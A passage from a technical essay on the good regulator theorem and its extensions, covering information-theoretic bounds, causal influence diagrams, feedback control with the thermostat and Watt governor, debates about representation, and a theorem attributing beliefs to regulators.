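The theorem follows because H(S) − H(S|M) is I(S;M).

The 2000 paper doesn't specify that B ranges over every distribution of S, but the theorem would be false otherwise. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four slots. Button A sends a ball in slot 1 or 2 to slot 1 and leaves a ball in slot 3 or 4 where it is. Button B sends a ball in slot 3 or 4 to slot 1, but moves a ball in slot 1 to slot 3 and a ball in slot 2 to slot 4. Pressing either button without knowing where the ball is lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A regulator that can detect whether the ball is in the first two slots or the last two can always send it to slot 1, which removes all 2 bits.

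The 1-bit reading therefore improves the result by 1.5 bits. The theorem still holds because B is 1 bit, the amount that button A removes when the ball is equally likely to be in slot 1 or 2. With 1,024 slots in each half and similar buttons, a 1-bit reading improves the result by 6 bits. Wentworth had asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation could unlock, and dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, answered "arbitrarily many". The tray shows that this is right for entropy if the comparison is with the best blind action for the actual distribution. The limit of one bit of improvement per bit of observation applies only to improvement over B.

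### Leave, flip and erase

Touchette and Lloyd's main example is a system with a single bit. Let S be a fair bit, and let the regulator either leave it or flip it. If it flips the bit whenever its reading M is 1, the outcome is Z = S XOR M, which is 0 when the reading is right and 1 when it is wrong. Neither action can lower the entropy on its own, because each one only relabels the states, so B is 0. An "erase" action, which sets the bit to 0 whatever it was, raises B to 1. The following table gives the results in bits:

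| Available actions | Reading | I(S;M) | B | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave, flip | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave, flip | Always right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave, flip | Wrong 10% of the time | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Leave, flip, erase | None | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the noisy reading, Z is 1 a tenth of the time, so its entropy is 0.469 bits and the regulator removes 0.531 bits. This equals the information the reading gives about S.

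When B is 0, the theorem becomes H(Z) ≥ H(S) − I(S;M). If M is the action itself, this bound is at least as strong as the entropy version of requisite variety, because the information an action carries about the state can't exceed the action's entropy.

A regulator can also waste information. Suppose a disturbance and the error in the regulator's reading of it are independent and follow normal distributions with the same variance. The reading then gives half a bit of information about the disturbance. A regulator that subtracts the whole reading cancels the disturbance but adds the error, so the spread is as large as before. If it subtracts half the reading, the variance halves and the entropy falls by the full half bit. Touchette and Lloyd attribute the waste to outcomes that still depend on the reading. After the full correction, a large reading suggests that the outcome is far from the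 target, while after the half correction the reading gives no information about the outcome.

### When the physics does the work

The theorem can be rearranged to show how much a regulator must know:

I(S;M) ≥ H(S) − H(Z) − B.

If the regulator can only leave or flip the bit, a 0.531-bit fall in entropy implies that the regulator has at least that much information about S. If it can also erase the bit, the same fall is no evidence that it has any information about S.

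Erasers are common, and the ground in the golf example is one. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, and a handbrake stops a car without measuring its speed. Touchette and Lloyd note that when a blind regulator lowers the system's entropy, the entropy of the regulator and its environment must rise by at least as much. A regulator that reads and flips the bit holds the entropy in its memory, because M still records what S was. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions an analogous result for physical entropy when a controller measures and acts repeatedly.

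A chaotic system's own dynamics increase the uncertainty that the regulator is trying to reduce. Suppose a particle is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval 1 cm long, and each step doubles the length of the interval whatever the regulator does. With a blind regulator, uncertainty about the particle's position grows by 1 bit per step, so B is −1. To keep the interval at 1 cm, the regulator has to find out before each step which half contains the particle, which takes 1 bit per step. Touchette and Lloyd apply the same argument to the logistic map, a simple equation that produces chaotic behaviour.

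The inference from performance to knowledge is weaker when people want a particular outcome. Suppose they want Z to be 1, and the regulator can leave, flip or erase the bit. No blind regulator can produce a 1 more than half the time, so a regulator that always produces a 1 must be using a reading. But the erase action makes B equal to 1, even though erasing always gives the wrong result, so the theorem implies nothing about what this regulator knows.

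### What the theorem implies about agents

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, explains the theorem for researchers who study whether anything that reliably brings about an outcome must contain a model of its environment. It calls regulators with I(S;M) = 0 blind and all others sighted. It describes the theorem as a "selection theorem" of the form "optimization implies mutual information with the environment". Unlike Conant and Ashby's result, the theorem applies to regulators that aren't optimal.

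The post compares earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs reduce noise without any information about the incoming sound, while the headphones detect the sound and produce an inverted wave to cancel it. The headphones' internal state therefore shares a lot of information with the sound.

In the post's main example, a computer picks a random string of five bits, and the player enters a string too. If the two match, the output is 00000, and otherwise it is the computer's string. A player who sees none of the computer's string can lower the entropy of the output from 5 bits to 4.94 at best, for example by always entering 11111. Seeing the first bit allows the player to lower it to 4.85, and seeing all five allows the player to lower it to 0. But a player who sees all five bits and flips every one never matches the string, so the entropy stays at 5 bits even though the two strings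 have 5 bits of mutual information.

The example also shows that the theorem's lower bound can be well below the amount of information a regulator has. A player who sees four bits and guesses that the last is 1 can lower the entropy to 2.83 bits, a reduction of 2.17. For any fixed entry, at most two of the computer's strings lead to the same output, so B is 1 bit. An observer who sees only the reduction can infer that the player has at least 1.17 bits of information, but the player has 4.

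The post suggests that mutual information is probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient. This is reasonable if a world model has to track the present state, though Harwood and colleagues showed, by counting optimal policies, that a policy can reflect knowledge of the environment without tracking its present state.

### Which observations can have value

Sometimes a causal diagram alone can show that an observation is useless. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, which are arrow diagrams with special points for decisions and utilities. An arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker observes the variable it comes from. They ask which variables have value of information, meaning they are worth observing before the decision. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls this an "observation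 incentive" and credits the idea of value of information to Howard (1966).

To test a variable, we add an arrow from it to the decision and follow every path from the variable to the utility that the decision affects, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The decision and the other observations can block a path:

- If a path passes through one of them, it is blocked there unless two arrows of the path meet head to head at that point.
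- If two arrows meet head to head at some other variable, the path is blocked there unless that variable influences the decision or one of the other observations.

If every path is blocked, the variable can't have any value. The technical term for this is d-separation.

In the earlier comparison of two sensors, the worse one was no help if its reading was just the better one's with noise added. In the diagram, its only path to the state passes through the better reading, so conditioning on that reading blocks the path. A sensor with independent errors has its own path to the state, which stays open.

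A variable that is independent of the state can still help a regulator when arrows from the two meet head-to-head at a third variable. Suppose interference flips a sensor's reading half the time, at random, so that the state and the interference both have arrows into the reading. Neither the reading nor the interference alone gives any information about the state, but a regulator that observes the reading and the interference together can work out the state.

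An open path means only that the variable could be valuable. Everitt and colleagues prove that whenever a path is open, some probabilities and payoffs make the variable valuable, so no test based on the diagram alone can do better. With other probabilities and payoffs, the variable may be worthless, like the second reading in the earlier guessing example. Their result covers single decisions judged by expected utility. The rule that blocked observations are useless also holds for entropy, because a regulator that uses such an observation gets the same distribution of outcomes as one that uses random numbers.

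A decision can depend on a variable that has no value of information. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school an applicant attends, the school affects the applicant's education, and education affects grades. Gender has no effect on grades, so observing it has no value. Observing race wouldn't help either, since the school is already an input. But an optimal predictor may still respond to race, because changing an applicant's race could change the school and therefore the prediction. This is called a response incentive, and it disappears if the school is removed from the predictor's inputs.

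### From information to knowledge of causes

A regulator can have complete information about the present state and still be unable to predict what would happen if someone changed part of the environment. Suppose X and S always agree, either because X causes S or because S causes X. The mutual information between them is the same in both cases. Now suppose someone forces X to be 1. If X causes S, the best guess about S is 1. If S causes X, then X is no longer evidence about S, and the best guess is the same as it would be without seeing X.

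Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, show that an agent needs this kind of knowledge to make good decisions after many different changes. They consider changes that replace a variable's value with a fixed function of that value, such as setting it to 1 or reversing it, and random mixtures of such changes. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain. In almost all decision problems that meet their conditions, someone who knows the agent's optimal policy for each of these changes can work out the arrows and probabilities for every variable that affects the utility.

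The proof works by finding mixtures at which the best decision switches. For example, suppose an agent has to guess S without seeing anything, and S is 1 with an unknown probability p below one half. A researcher tells the agent that someone will force S to be 1 with probability q. The agent should switch its guess from 0 to 1 when q + (1 − q)p reaches one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, then p is 0.2.

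An approximate version of the result holds when the agent's decisions are imperfect. If the agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, the researcher can recover an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, although the model may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt tested this on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables.

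*Robust agents learn causal world models* describes its theorem as a "more precise, causal good regulator theorem". The theorem implies much more about the environment than the 1970 result, but it requires much more of the agent, which has to cope with changes to every variable in the environment. Like the result in *General agents contain world models*, it doesn't identify any part of the agent that stores the model.

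The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change any environment variable that affects its utility. The 1970 setting can meet this condition, because the outcome Z can be treated as part of the utility function. But the condition fails for a regulator that keeps acting on the system it senses, since each action changes the states it will face next. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such cases but haven't proved it.

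## Feedback, the Watt governor and representation

A thermostat measures the room temperature, which is the outcome it controls. It has no sensor for the weather, an open window or anything else that might change that temperature. In the 1970 proof, by contrast, the regulator responds to the state of the system, S, and the outcome, Z, comes afterwards.

### Whether the theorem applies to a thermostat

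Harwood's explanation of the theorem uses a thermostat as its main example. S is the fluctuating outdoor temperature, R is the heating and Z is the room temperature. Richard Kennaway objected in the comments that an ordinary thermostat has no arrow from S to R. Its action depends on Z and on the temperature the user sets, and Z depends on its action, so the arrows form a loop. He concluded that the theorem doesn't apply to any control system that senses the variable it controls, which in his view means every control system.

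Harwood replied that diagrams of this kind can't contain loops, and that his showed a single time step. To represent feedback, we can unroll the loop by drawing a copy of each variable for every step. A further comment pointed out that the unrolled diagram still has no arrow from S to R. The first outcome, Z₁, influences the second action, R₂, which combines with S₂ to produce Z₂, and so on.

Kennaway wasn't satisfied with unrolling either. A room thermostat works in continuous time, and the causal relations in a more complicated system may look different depending on the time step. The unrolled diagram also has no end, so people can reason about it only by using its repetition, which he regards as using a loop without admitting it. Another commenter answered that heat takes time to reach the sensor, often a minute or more, so a diagram with much shorter steps loses nothing.

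Unrolling makes the later theorems' results about posteriors relevant, because the regulator's past actions and their outcomes are an observation X that gives partial information about the present S. S then has to include the room's present temperature, which directly affects the next temperature. If a cold spell lasts for days, the past hour's heating and temperatures are good evidence about how much heat the house will lose in the next hour. If disturbances were independent of one another, past heating and temperatures would give no evidence about the next disturbance. The 1970 theorem still doesn't cover the thermostat, because its proof needs a regulator that can respond to the exact state.

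Kennaway's other point was that good control needs very little knowledge. A simple thermostat turns the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. With a heater twice as powerful, the thermostat would work as well as before and could also cope with colder weather. For more precision, engineers use a PID controller, which responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Kennaway looked at the manual for one precision temperature controller and found no sign of a model. The controller senses only the temperature.

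The other commenter replied that the theorem is about optimal regulators, and that PID controllers aren't optimal in general. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it removes the support for most of the advice to designers, because a theorem about optimal regulators doesn't show that a thermostat that works well enough needs a model.

Commenters also looked for regulators that do fit the original diagram. One suggested a dishwasher, which runs its programme without checking the plates, and another suggested a robot that estimates its position from the turning of its wheels. Kennaway answered that the robot controls only its estimated position, which may drift from the real one. A heating controller without an indoor thermometer would need information about the temperature outside, the conductivity of the walls, the power of the heater and the number of people and pets in the room. The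 designer would still need a thermometer to calibrate the controller.

A thermostat has no outdoor sensor, but its behaviour depends on the weather. Suppose a house loses 100 watts for every degree of difference between inside and outside, and has a 4,000-watt heater. To stay near 20°C when it is 10°C outside, the house needs 1,000 watts on average, so the heater runs a quarter of the time. When it is 0°C outside, the heater runs half the time. Over a long enough period, the regulator's average action is therefore a function of the outside temperature. Inferring that temperature from the heater's running time would also require knowing the heater's power, because an 8,000-watt heater would run only an eighth of the time at 10°C and a quarter of the time at 0°C.

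### Error control and cause control

Conant and Ashby expected readers to ask about feedback. They distinguish cause-controlled regulation, in which the regulator acts on the disturbance itself, from error-controlled regulation, in which it acts on the deviation the disturbance has produced. In their second diagram, which shows error control, the regulator still receives information about the disturbance, but only after it has passed through the system. They claim the theorem applies to both kinds, but call error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because it can't reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero.

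Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow. A centre in its brain responds to a fall in blood temperature by making the muscles and liver produce more heat, but the blood has to cool first. If someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, a sensitive recorder in its brain shows the temperature rising without falling first, because nerves in the skin have detected the cold and the body has reacted before the error occurs. They conclude that the error-controlled reflex is only a reserve, and that the higher organisms evolve towards cause control. Engineers call this kind of anticipation feedforward control.

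Conant and Ashby's claim about entropy doesn't follow from the setting of their own proof. In that setting, a regulator that sees S exactly can often keep the outcome constant, as in the three-state example, whether its information comes directly from the disturbance or through the system. The claim makes sense only if the deviation that the regulator senses is part of the outcome, as the cow's blood temperature is. A regulator that learns about the disturbance only from the outcome can't respond until the disturbance has affected the outcome. Conant and Ashby cite Conant's 1969 paper for this argument, which they describe as a difference between conserving and losing the information that flows from the disturbance to the outcome.

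Error control also has an advantage they don't mention. Unlike the pilot who reacts only to storm clouds, an error-controlled regulator can respond to a disturbance its designer never thought of, as long as the disturbance changes the outcome. It also doesn't need advance information about how large an effect each cause will have.

### A controller that removes the error

A small example can test the claim that error control never fully succeeds. Let d be a disturbance, u the controller's action and e = u + d the error. Suppose d is always 4, and u starts at 0. An integral controller adds up past errors, so that its action depends on all of them. Here it changes u to u − 0.5e at each step. A proportional controller responds only to the latest error, and here it sets u to −0.5e. The two behave as follows:

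| Step | Integral: u | Integral: e | Proportional: u | Proportional: e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | −3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | −3.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| In the long run | −4 | 0 | −1.33 | 2.67 |

The proportional controller never fully removes the error, because with no error it would take no action. The integral controller can keep u at −4 with no error. A cause-controlled regulator might do worse than the integral controller. If its sensor for d read 10% too low, it would set u to −3.6 and leave a permanent error of 0.4.

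Whether the integral controller refutes Conant and Ashby depends on what counts as the outcome. If Z is the error after the controller has settled, it is zero for every constant disturbance, so its entropy is zero. If Z is the whole sequence of errors, the first error equals the disturbance d, so the entropy of Z is at least that of d, and Conant and Ashby are right. The settled error is probably what matters for a warehouse kept at one temperature all winter, but the first error could matter most for a patient whose blood pressure must never fall below a certain level.

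Once the controller has settled, u = −d. Its action is then a function of the disturbance, as in the 1970 theorem, although the controller never sensed d directly. While the error is zero, u stays constant, as the disturbance does. This is the simplest case of the internal model principle.

The controller's state contains complete information about d long before the controller settles. After one step u is −d/2, so anyone who knew the rule and the number of steps could calculate d exactly from u, although half the error remains. Later steps add no information about d to the controller's state, but they bring the action closer to the one that cancels the disturbance.

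If d changes, the next error is half the present error plus the latest change in d. After a single jump in d, the error therefore halves at each step, as before. If d rises by 1 at every step, the integral controller's error settles at 2.

Now suppose that d goes up or down by 1 at each step, on the toss of a fair coin. A controller that acts only on past errors has to set u before the coin lands, so it can't bring the entropy of the next error below 1 bit. It can reach this limit by subtracting the whole of each error instead of half, because the next error is then always the latest change in d. A regulator that receives the result of the toss before acting can keep the error at zero, so cause control is better in this case, as Conant and Ashby claim.

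Feedback can even increase the error. If a new coin toss sets d to 1 or −1 each time, the last error doesn't help predict the next disturbance. The integral controller in the table then has a mean squared error of 4/3, compared with 1 for a controller that does nothing.

### The Watt governor

The best-known error-controlled regulator in philosophy is the governor that James Watt used on his steam engines. *The Watt Governor* (Leine, 2004) dates it to 1787. The engine turns a vertical spindle that carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

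Gravity pulls each ball back along its arc in proportion to (g/l) sin θ, where θ is the angle between the arm and the spindle, l is the length of the arm and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The rotation pushes it outwards in proportion to ω² cos θ sin θ, where ω is the spindle's speed. The arm is steady when these are equal, so

cos θ = g/(lω²).

With arms half a metre long, the steady angle is about 38° at 5 radians per second and 57° at 6. Below about 4.4 radians per second, the equation has no solution and the arms hang straight down.

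Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, points out that the governor lets the engine's speed vary with its load, although people usually describe it as keeping the speed constant, and that it couldn't work otherwise. Suppose the engine drives several looms and somebody connects another. The engine now needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open than before. The arms therefore have to stay lower, which requires the engine to run more slowly.

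The governor is a proportional controller. In a simplified equation that Weinberger takes from a history of control,

P₁ = k(ω_r − ω) + b,

where P₁ is the turning force from the steam, ω_r is a reference speed, and k and b are constants. For example, let k be 10, b be 50 and ω_r be 6. The engine runs at 6 when the load is 50, but when the load rises to 55, it settles at 5.5 and the arms drop from 57° to about 50°. A larger k would make the change in speed smaller. To remove it altogether, a controller has to keep track of past errors, as cruise control in a car does. According to Weinberger, engineers didn't achieve this until the 1920s.

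Weinberger thinks the emphasis on constant speed hides what the governor does best, which is to match the supply of steam to the load. The speed changes whenever the force from the steam differs from the load, so the two must be equal when the speed is steady. The load therefore determines the supply of steam, even though no part of the governor measures the load.

A bathtub works in a similar way. If someone turns up the tap, the water rises until the pressure at the drain makes the outflow equal to the inflow. Widening the drain increases the outflow at first, but the water level then falls until the outflow matches the inflow again. In the long run, the size of the drain affects only the depth, because the tap determines the outflow.

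This analysis helps with the dispute about the thermostat. From moment to moment, the governor's speed determines the angle of its arms, the angle determines the flow of steam, and the steam and the load determine how the speed changes. Kennaway is right that no arrow runs directly from the disturbance to the regulator. But in Weinberger's diagram of the steady state, an arrow runs from the load to the steam. Each diagram is correct for its own timescale, though Weinberger's holds only while the loop can operate freely. If another motor held the spindle at a fixed speed, the valve would stay where it was whatever the load.

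### Van Gelder's argument

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to argue that cognition might not need representations. He compared it with an imaginary governor that works like a computer program, measuring the engine's speed and checking it against the desired speed. If the two differed, the program would measure the steam pressure, calculate the necessary change, adjust the valve and start again. Watt's governor does the same job without these separate steps, and van Gelder suggested that minds might be more like Watt's governor than like the program.

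Van Gelder accepts that a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so lets a system behave appropriately towards it. In the Watt governor, the obvious candidate is the angle of the arms, which might stand in for the engine's speed. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel answers four arguments that van Gelder gives against treating the angle as a representation.

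Bechtel takes the key argument to be that representation doesn't help to explain the governor, since the standard explanations never mention it. He replies that they don't need to use the word, as long as they describe a state that stands in for another. Because the speed of a flywheel can't move a valve directly, Watt added the spindle and arms to convert the speed into a form that the valve's linkage could use. Nobody can understand the governor without understanding this conversion.

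Van Gelder also argues that a correlation between arm angle and engine speed isn't enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, and adds that something must use the state because of the information it carries, as the valve does in the governor. Bechtel's example is a set of cells in the frog's retina that fire when small dark shapes move past. Researchers call them bug detectors rather than small-moving-blob detectors because the frog responds to their firing in a way suited to catching bugs.

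Van Gelder next argues that angle and speed don't correlate properly, because the arms lag whenever the speed is changing. If the spindle in the example above suddenly sped up from 5 to 6 radians per second, the arms would stay near 38° for a moment, which is the wrong angle for the new speed. Bechtel doesn't think this is a problem, because a representation can be inaccurate. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, he argues that a radiation detector's alarm would represent a leak even if every alarm so far had been false.

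The argument van Gelder considers deepest is that arm angle and engine speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he thinks is too subtle to describe as representation. Bechtel replies that a state can stand in for something while also affecting it. This seems right, since a speedometer needle still represents the car's speed when the driver reads it and slows down.

Bechtel's reply depends heavily on the governor's history. The linkage "uses" the angle of the arms only in the sense that the arms push it, much as the water in a bathtub pushes on the drain. The arms differ from the water because Watt put them there for a purpose. Bechtel explains purpose by past selection, either biological or social, so if an identical governor came together by accident, its arms would not represent anything, although it would regulate the engine equally well.

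We also need to know the governor's purpose to determine what the angle represents. In the steady state, each angle corresponds to one speed and one load, so the angle carries the same information about both. Bechtel takes it to represent speed, because Watt wanted the valve to respond to speed. Someone who thinks, like Weinberger, that the governor's more important function is to match steam to load could argue that the angle represents load.

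Later writers have mostly tried to explain why the debate didn't end. Tonneau thinks that van Gelder and Bechtel probably had different conceptions of representation in mind. Isaac objects to drawing conclusions about minds from intuitions about a machine as simple as the governor. He suggests that people who study the body's role in cognition should instead compare cognition to an analog computer such as the MONIAC, which used flowing water to model a national economy. Like the governor, the MONIAC is a continuous physical system, but an explanation of what it does has to mention the money that the water represents.

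Even if Bechtel is right that the governor has representations, his conclusion is modest. He describes them as very low-level and leaves open whether an organism needs anything more sophisticated, such as concepts. The governor also does not represent its goal. Weinberger argues that no part of a proportional governor corresponds to the desired speed, whereas an integral controller must track both the desired value and deviations from it.

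### Information, representation and prediction

People who call a regulator a model may mean that its state carries information about the system, represents the system, or predicts what the system will do. To carry information, the state only has to be statistically related to the system, as the depth of water in a bathtub is to the flow from the tap. On Bechtel's account, to represent the system, the state must also be used by something because of that information. To predict, the regulator must have a state it can use to prepare for something that hasn't affected it yet.

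The governor's arms carry information about the engine's speed, and Bechtel makes a good case that they represent it. But they don't predict changes in the load. When someone connects another loom, the governor doesn't respond until the engine slows. The cow's skin does give advance warning, since cold at the skin is a sign that the blood will soon cool.

An integral controller is harder to classify. By keeping u at −4, it acts as if the disturbance will be the same at the next step, but it would do so whatever the disturbance was about to do. A controller could make a real forecast by calculating d from each error and assuming that d will next change by the same amount as last time. This helps only to the extent that d is predictable. When d rises by 1 at every step, the forecasting controller removes the error completely after two observations, while the integral controller's error stays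 at 2. When d is equally likely to rise or fall by 1 at each step, the forecasting controller's mean squared error is 2, compared with 1 for a controller that assumes d will stay the same.

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described even simpler regulators in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. One vehicle has a light sensor and a wheel on each side, and each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. If a lamp is on the left, the left sensor receives more light and the right wheel turns faster, so the vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it approaches. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side instead, the vehicle turns away. Braitenberg called the first behaviour aggression and the second fear. He thought people who saw only the behaviour would tend to imagine a much more complicated mechanism inside.

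The difference between the two wheel speeds carries information about the lamp's direction. By Bechtel's standard, the sensors' signals also represent the light, since the designer included them for the wheels to use. But the vehicle has no memory, so if the lamp goes out, nothing inside the vehicle indicates where the lamp was.

In work published in 2003, Randall Beer used simulated evolution to produce a small neural network for an agent that moves left and right while objects fall towards it. The agent has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It moves back and forth beneath an object before either staying or moving away, so what it senses depends partly on its own movements. Beer explained its success with equations for the network, the body and the falling object together, and didn't look for a part of the network that stands for "circle".

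Explaining an agent's behavior with the mathematics of dynamical systems doesn't rule out representations. Zednik (2011) argues that some dynamical explanations also describe mechanisms, with parts that do particular jobs, and that it may be possible to look for representations among those parts. The equations and an account of the agent's representations could then describe the same process.

The case for looking for a representation is stronger when the agent has to respond to something that is no longer there. In a later task that Beer studied with Paul Williams, two circles fall one after the other, and the right response to the second depends on whether it is larger or smaller than the first. An agent that does this reliably must carry information about the first circle's size after that circle has gone. It could hold the information in its network, or in its position, by standing in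 a different place after a large circle than after a small one. An experimenter could check by moving the agent to the same place after every first circle. If the agent could then no longer compare the sizes, it had been using its position as a memory.

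## Interpreting a regulator as holding beliefs

Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's circle-catching agent do their tasks with no obvious model inside them, so they look like counterexamples to the claim in the 1970 paper's title. Virgo and colleagues presented a theorem that covers such agents at the artificial life conference ALIFE 2025. They prove that an observer can consistently describe any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, even when it has no obvious model among its parts.

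Roughly, the regulator is a model in the 1970 theorem and has a model in the new one. The 1970 theorem uses a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions, whereas the new theorem maps each internal state of the agent to a set of states that the environment might be in.

### Good sets and regulating sets

The agent has an internal state m, and the environment has a state s. Each time step has three parts:

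1. The agent takes an action r, which depends only on m.
2. The environment moves to a new state s′ and produces a sensor value o. Both depend only on s and r.
3. The agent moves to a new state m′, which depends only on m and o.

Nothing is random, and the sensor value may reveal very little about s.

The observer also specifies a good set G of pairs (m, s) that count as success. For a thermostat, G could contain every pair in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C. For an animal, it could contain every pair in which the animal's own temperature is safe, whatever the weather. The measure of success is therefore closer to Sommerhoff's set of good outcomes than to low entropy.

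Starting in G doesn't guarantee staying there. A room at 25°C with the heater on is in G but may be too warm one step later. Virgo and colleagues therefore define a regulating set, written K here, as a non-empty part of G that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. If (m, s) is in K, then so is (m′, s′). An agent is a good regulator if at least one such set exists, because an agent that starts in K will succeed forever.

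### Beliefs as sets of possibilities

The belief map assigns to each agent state the environment states that can accompany it within K:

ψ(m) = {s : (m, s) is in K}.

An observer can read ψ(m) as what the agent believes when it is in state m. These beliefs only separate possible states of the environment from impossible ones, without assigning probabilities. If ψ(m) contains one state, the agent is certain, and if it contains every state, the agent is completely ignorant. If ψ(m) is empty, the belief is contradictory, since no state could make it true.

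To count as beliefs, the sets also have to change in the way a reasonable person's beliefs would. Suppose someone knows that the environment's state is in a set B, takes action r and then receives the sensor value o. They can work out what each state in B would have led to, and discard any that would have produced a different sensor value. The new states that remain are

update(B, r, o) = {s′ : under action r, some s in B leads to s′ and o}.

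Virgo and colleagues let this person forget things. The next belief may be any set that contains update(B, r, o), so it can be vaguer than the evidence allows, but it can't exclude a state that is still possible. The belief map is consistent if, for every m and o,

update(ψ(m), r, o) ⊆ ψ(m′),

where r is the action the agent takes in state m, m′ is its next state after receiving o, and ⊆ means "is contained in". If o couldn't have occurred according to the agent's beliefs, the left side is empty and the agent may believe anything next.

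### The theorem and its proof

The main step is to show that the belief map is consistent if and only if the agent and environment, once in K, never leave it. For any m and any s in ψ(m), the pair (m, s) is in K. One step later the pair is (m′, s′), which is in K if and only if s′ is in ψ(m′).

For fixed m and o, update(ψ(m), r, o) is the set of new states s′ that come from the states s in ψ(m) that produce o. Every s′ in this set belongs to ψ(m′) if and only if update(ψ(m), r, o) ⊆ ψ(m′), which is the consistency condition.

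The good set can also be turned into a map. Let φ(m) be the set of environment states that would satisfy the goal while the agent is in state m. Each part of the definition of a regulating set then has a counterpart in terms of beliefs:

| Regulation | Attributed beliefs |
|---|---|
| The agent and environment never leave K | Beliefs update consistently |
| K is not empty | In at least one agent state, the belief is not contradictory |
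| K lies inside G | ψ(m) ⊆ φ(m): in every state, the agent believes its goal is met |

The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator, with good set G and regulating set K, exactly when its attributed beliefs meet all the conditions on the right.

This version justifies the "every" in Conant and Ashby's title, because it covers even unnecessarily complex regulators. It also avoids several assumptions of the internal model principle. The earlier result by Baltieri and colleagues, for example, requires a controller that can fully observe the plant.

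The theorem is easy to prove because K and ψ contain the same information. K is a list of pairs, and ψ is the same list sorted by agent state. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the two maps as the regulating set and the good set "in disguise". Their contribution is to show that staying in K and updating beliefs consistently are the same condition.

### Two agents with the same beliefs

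Suppose the environment alternates between 0 and 1 whatever the agent does. The sensor reads the present state, so o = s, and then the environment switches to 1 − s. The goal is for the agent's state to match the environment's, so G contains the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

A sensing agent can achieve this by setting m to 1 − o at each step. From (0, 0) the sensor reads 0, the environment moves to 1 and so does the agent. From (1, 1) both return to 0. The regulating set K is therefore the whole of G, and the belief map is

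ψ(0) = {0} and ψ(1) = {1}.

The agent is always certain and always right. When m is 0 and the sensor reads 0, the agent comes to believe that the environment is now 1. A reading of 1 would be impossible according to the agent's beliefs in this case, so the theorem puts no condition on how the agent responds to it.

A different agent ignores the sensor and sets m to 1 − m. Within K the sensor reading always equals m, so the two agents behave identically there and have the same K and the same belief map.

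The two agents behave differently outside K. If the agent starts at 0 and the environment at 1, the sensing agent corrects itself in one step, while the agent that ignores its sensor stays wrong forever. The belief map doesn't show this difference, although most people would consider it important. An observer could detect it by also requiring the agent to reach K from any starting point, as the internal model principle does.

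An agent that stays at 0 is right on every other step, and the theorem correctly excludes it. If it believed {0}, consistency would require it to believe {1} one step later, but it has only one state, so its belief cannot change. It could consistently believe {0, 1}, but that set includes a state in which its goal is not met.

Baltieri and colleagues had already found that internal models in control theory correspond to beliefs like those in the alternating example. Such a model assigns one controller state to each state of the modelled system, so each controller state can be interpreted as a belief that the system is in one of the states it is assigned to. These beliefs never overlap, since each system state has only one controller state, and the way they change doesn't depend on what the controller observes. Beliefs can normally overlap and respond to evidence, so Baltieri and colleagues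 conclude that interpreting a system's states as beliefs is a more general way of attributing a model to it.

### The doorstop and the detective

Virgo and colleagues' example of a trivial model is a doorstop, which has only one state and works just by being there.

Suppose the door can be wide open, resting against the stop, or shut. A breeze moves a wide-open door until it rests against the stop, where it stays. A shut door stays shut. If the goal is to keep the door from shutting, the largest regulating set pairs the doorstop with the positions "wide open" and "resting". An observer can therefore say the doorstop believes that the door is in one of these two positions.

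This belief never changes, which is possible only because the theorem allows forgetting. A person who began with the same belief could infer after one step that the door was resting against the stop. Because the doorstop has only one state, it can have only one belief, and the observer has to describe it as drawing this conclusion and immediately forgetting it. Thobani's golf putter can have a constant belief in the same way.

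Their contrasting example is a detective, whose beliefs do change. Suppose one of three suspects, A, B or C, is guilty. The environment's state is the identity of the guilty suspect, which stays the same. The detective investigates A and accuses A if the evidence shows guilt. Otherwise the detective investigates B, and then accuses either B or C. The good set excludes only wrong accusations. If K includes all three possible culprits at the start, the belief map is:

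| Detective's state | Possible culprits |
|---|---|
| Has investigated nobody | A, B, C |
| Has cleared A | B, C |
| Accuses A | A |
| Accuses B | B |
| Accuses C | C |

These beliefs overlap and depend on the evidence, so they aren't of the restricted kind that comes from a control-theory model.

Beliefs have to differ like this if the agent starts in the same state in two cases in K and no single agent state would later satisfy the goal in both. The agent must then be in different states in the two cases, or it would fail in one of them. Its beliefs must also differ, because each has to include the actual environment state and exclude the other. This resembles the half of Wentworth's memory proof in which different posteriors require different memories.

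Both conditions matter. A detective who always accuses A is a good regulator if K contains only the case in which A is guilty, and the observer always attributes to this detective the belief that A did it. A detective who never accuses anybody is a good regulator for all three cases, because the good set excludes only wrong accusations. To rule out this second detective, the observer would have to include a deadline in the environment's state and count missing it as a failure.

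### Whether trivial models answer the objection

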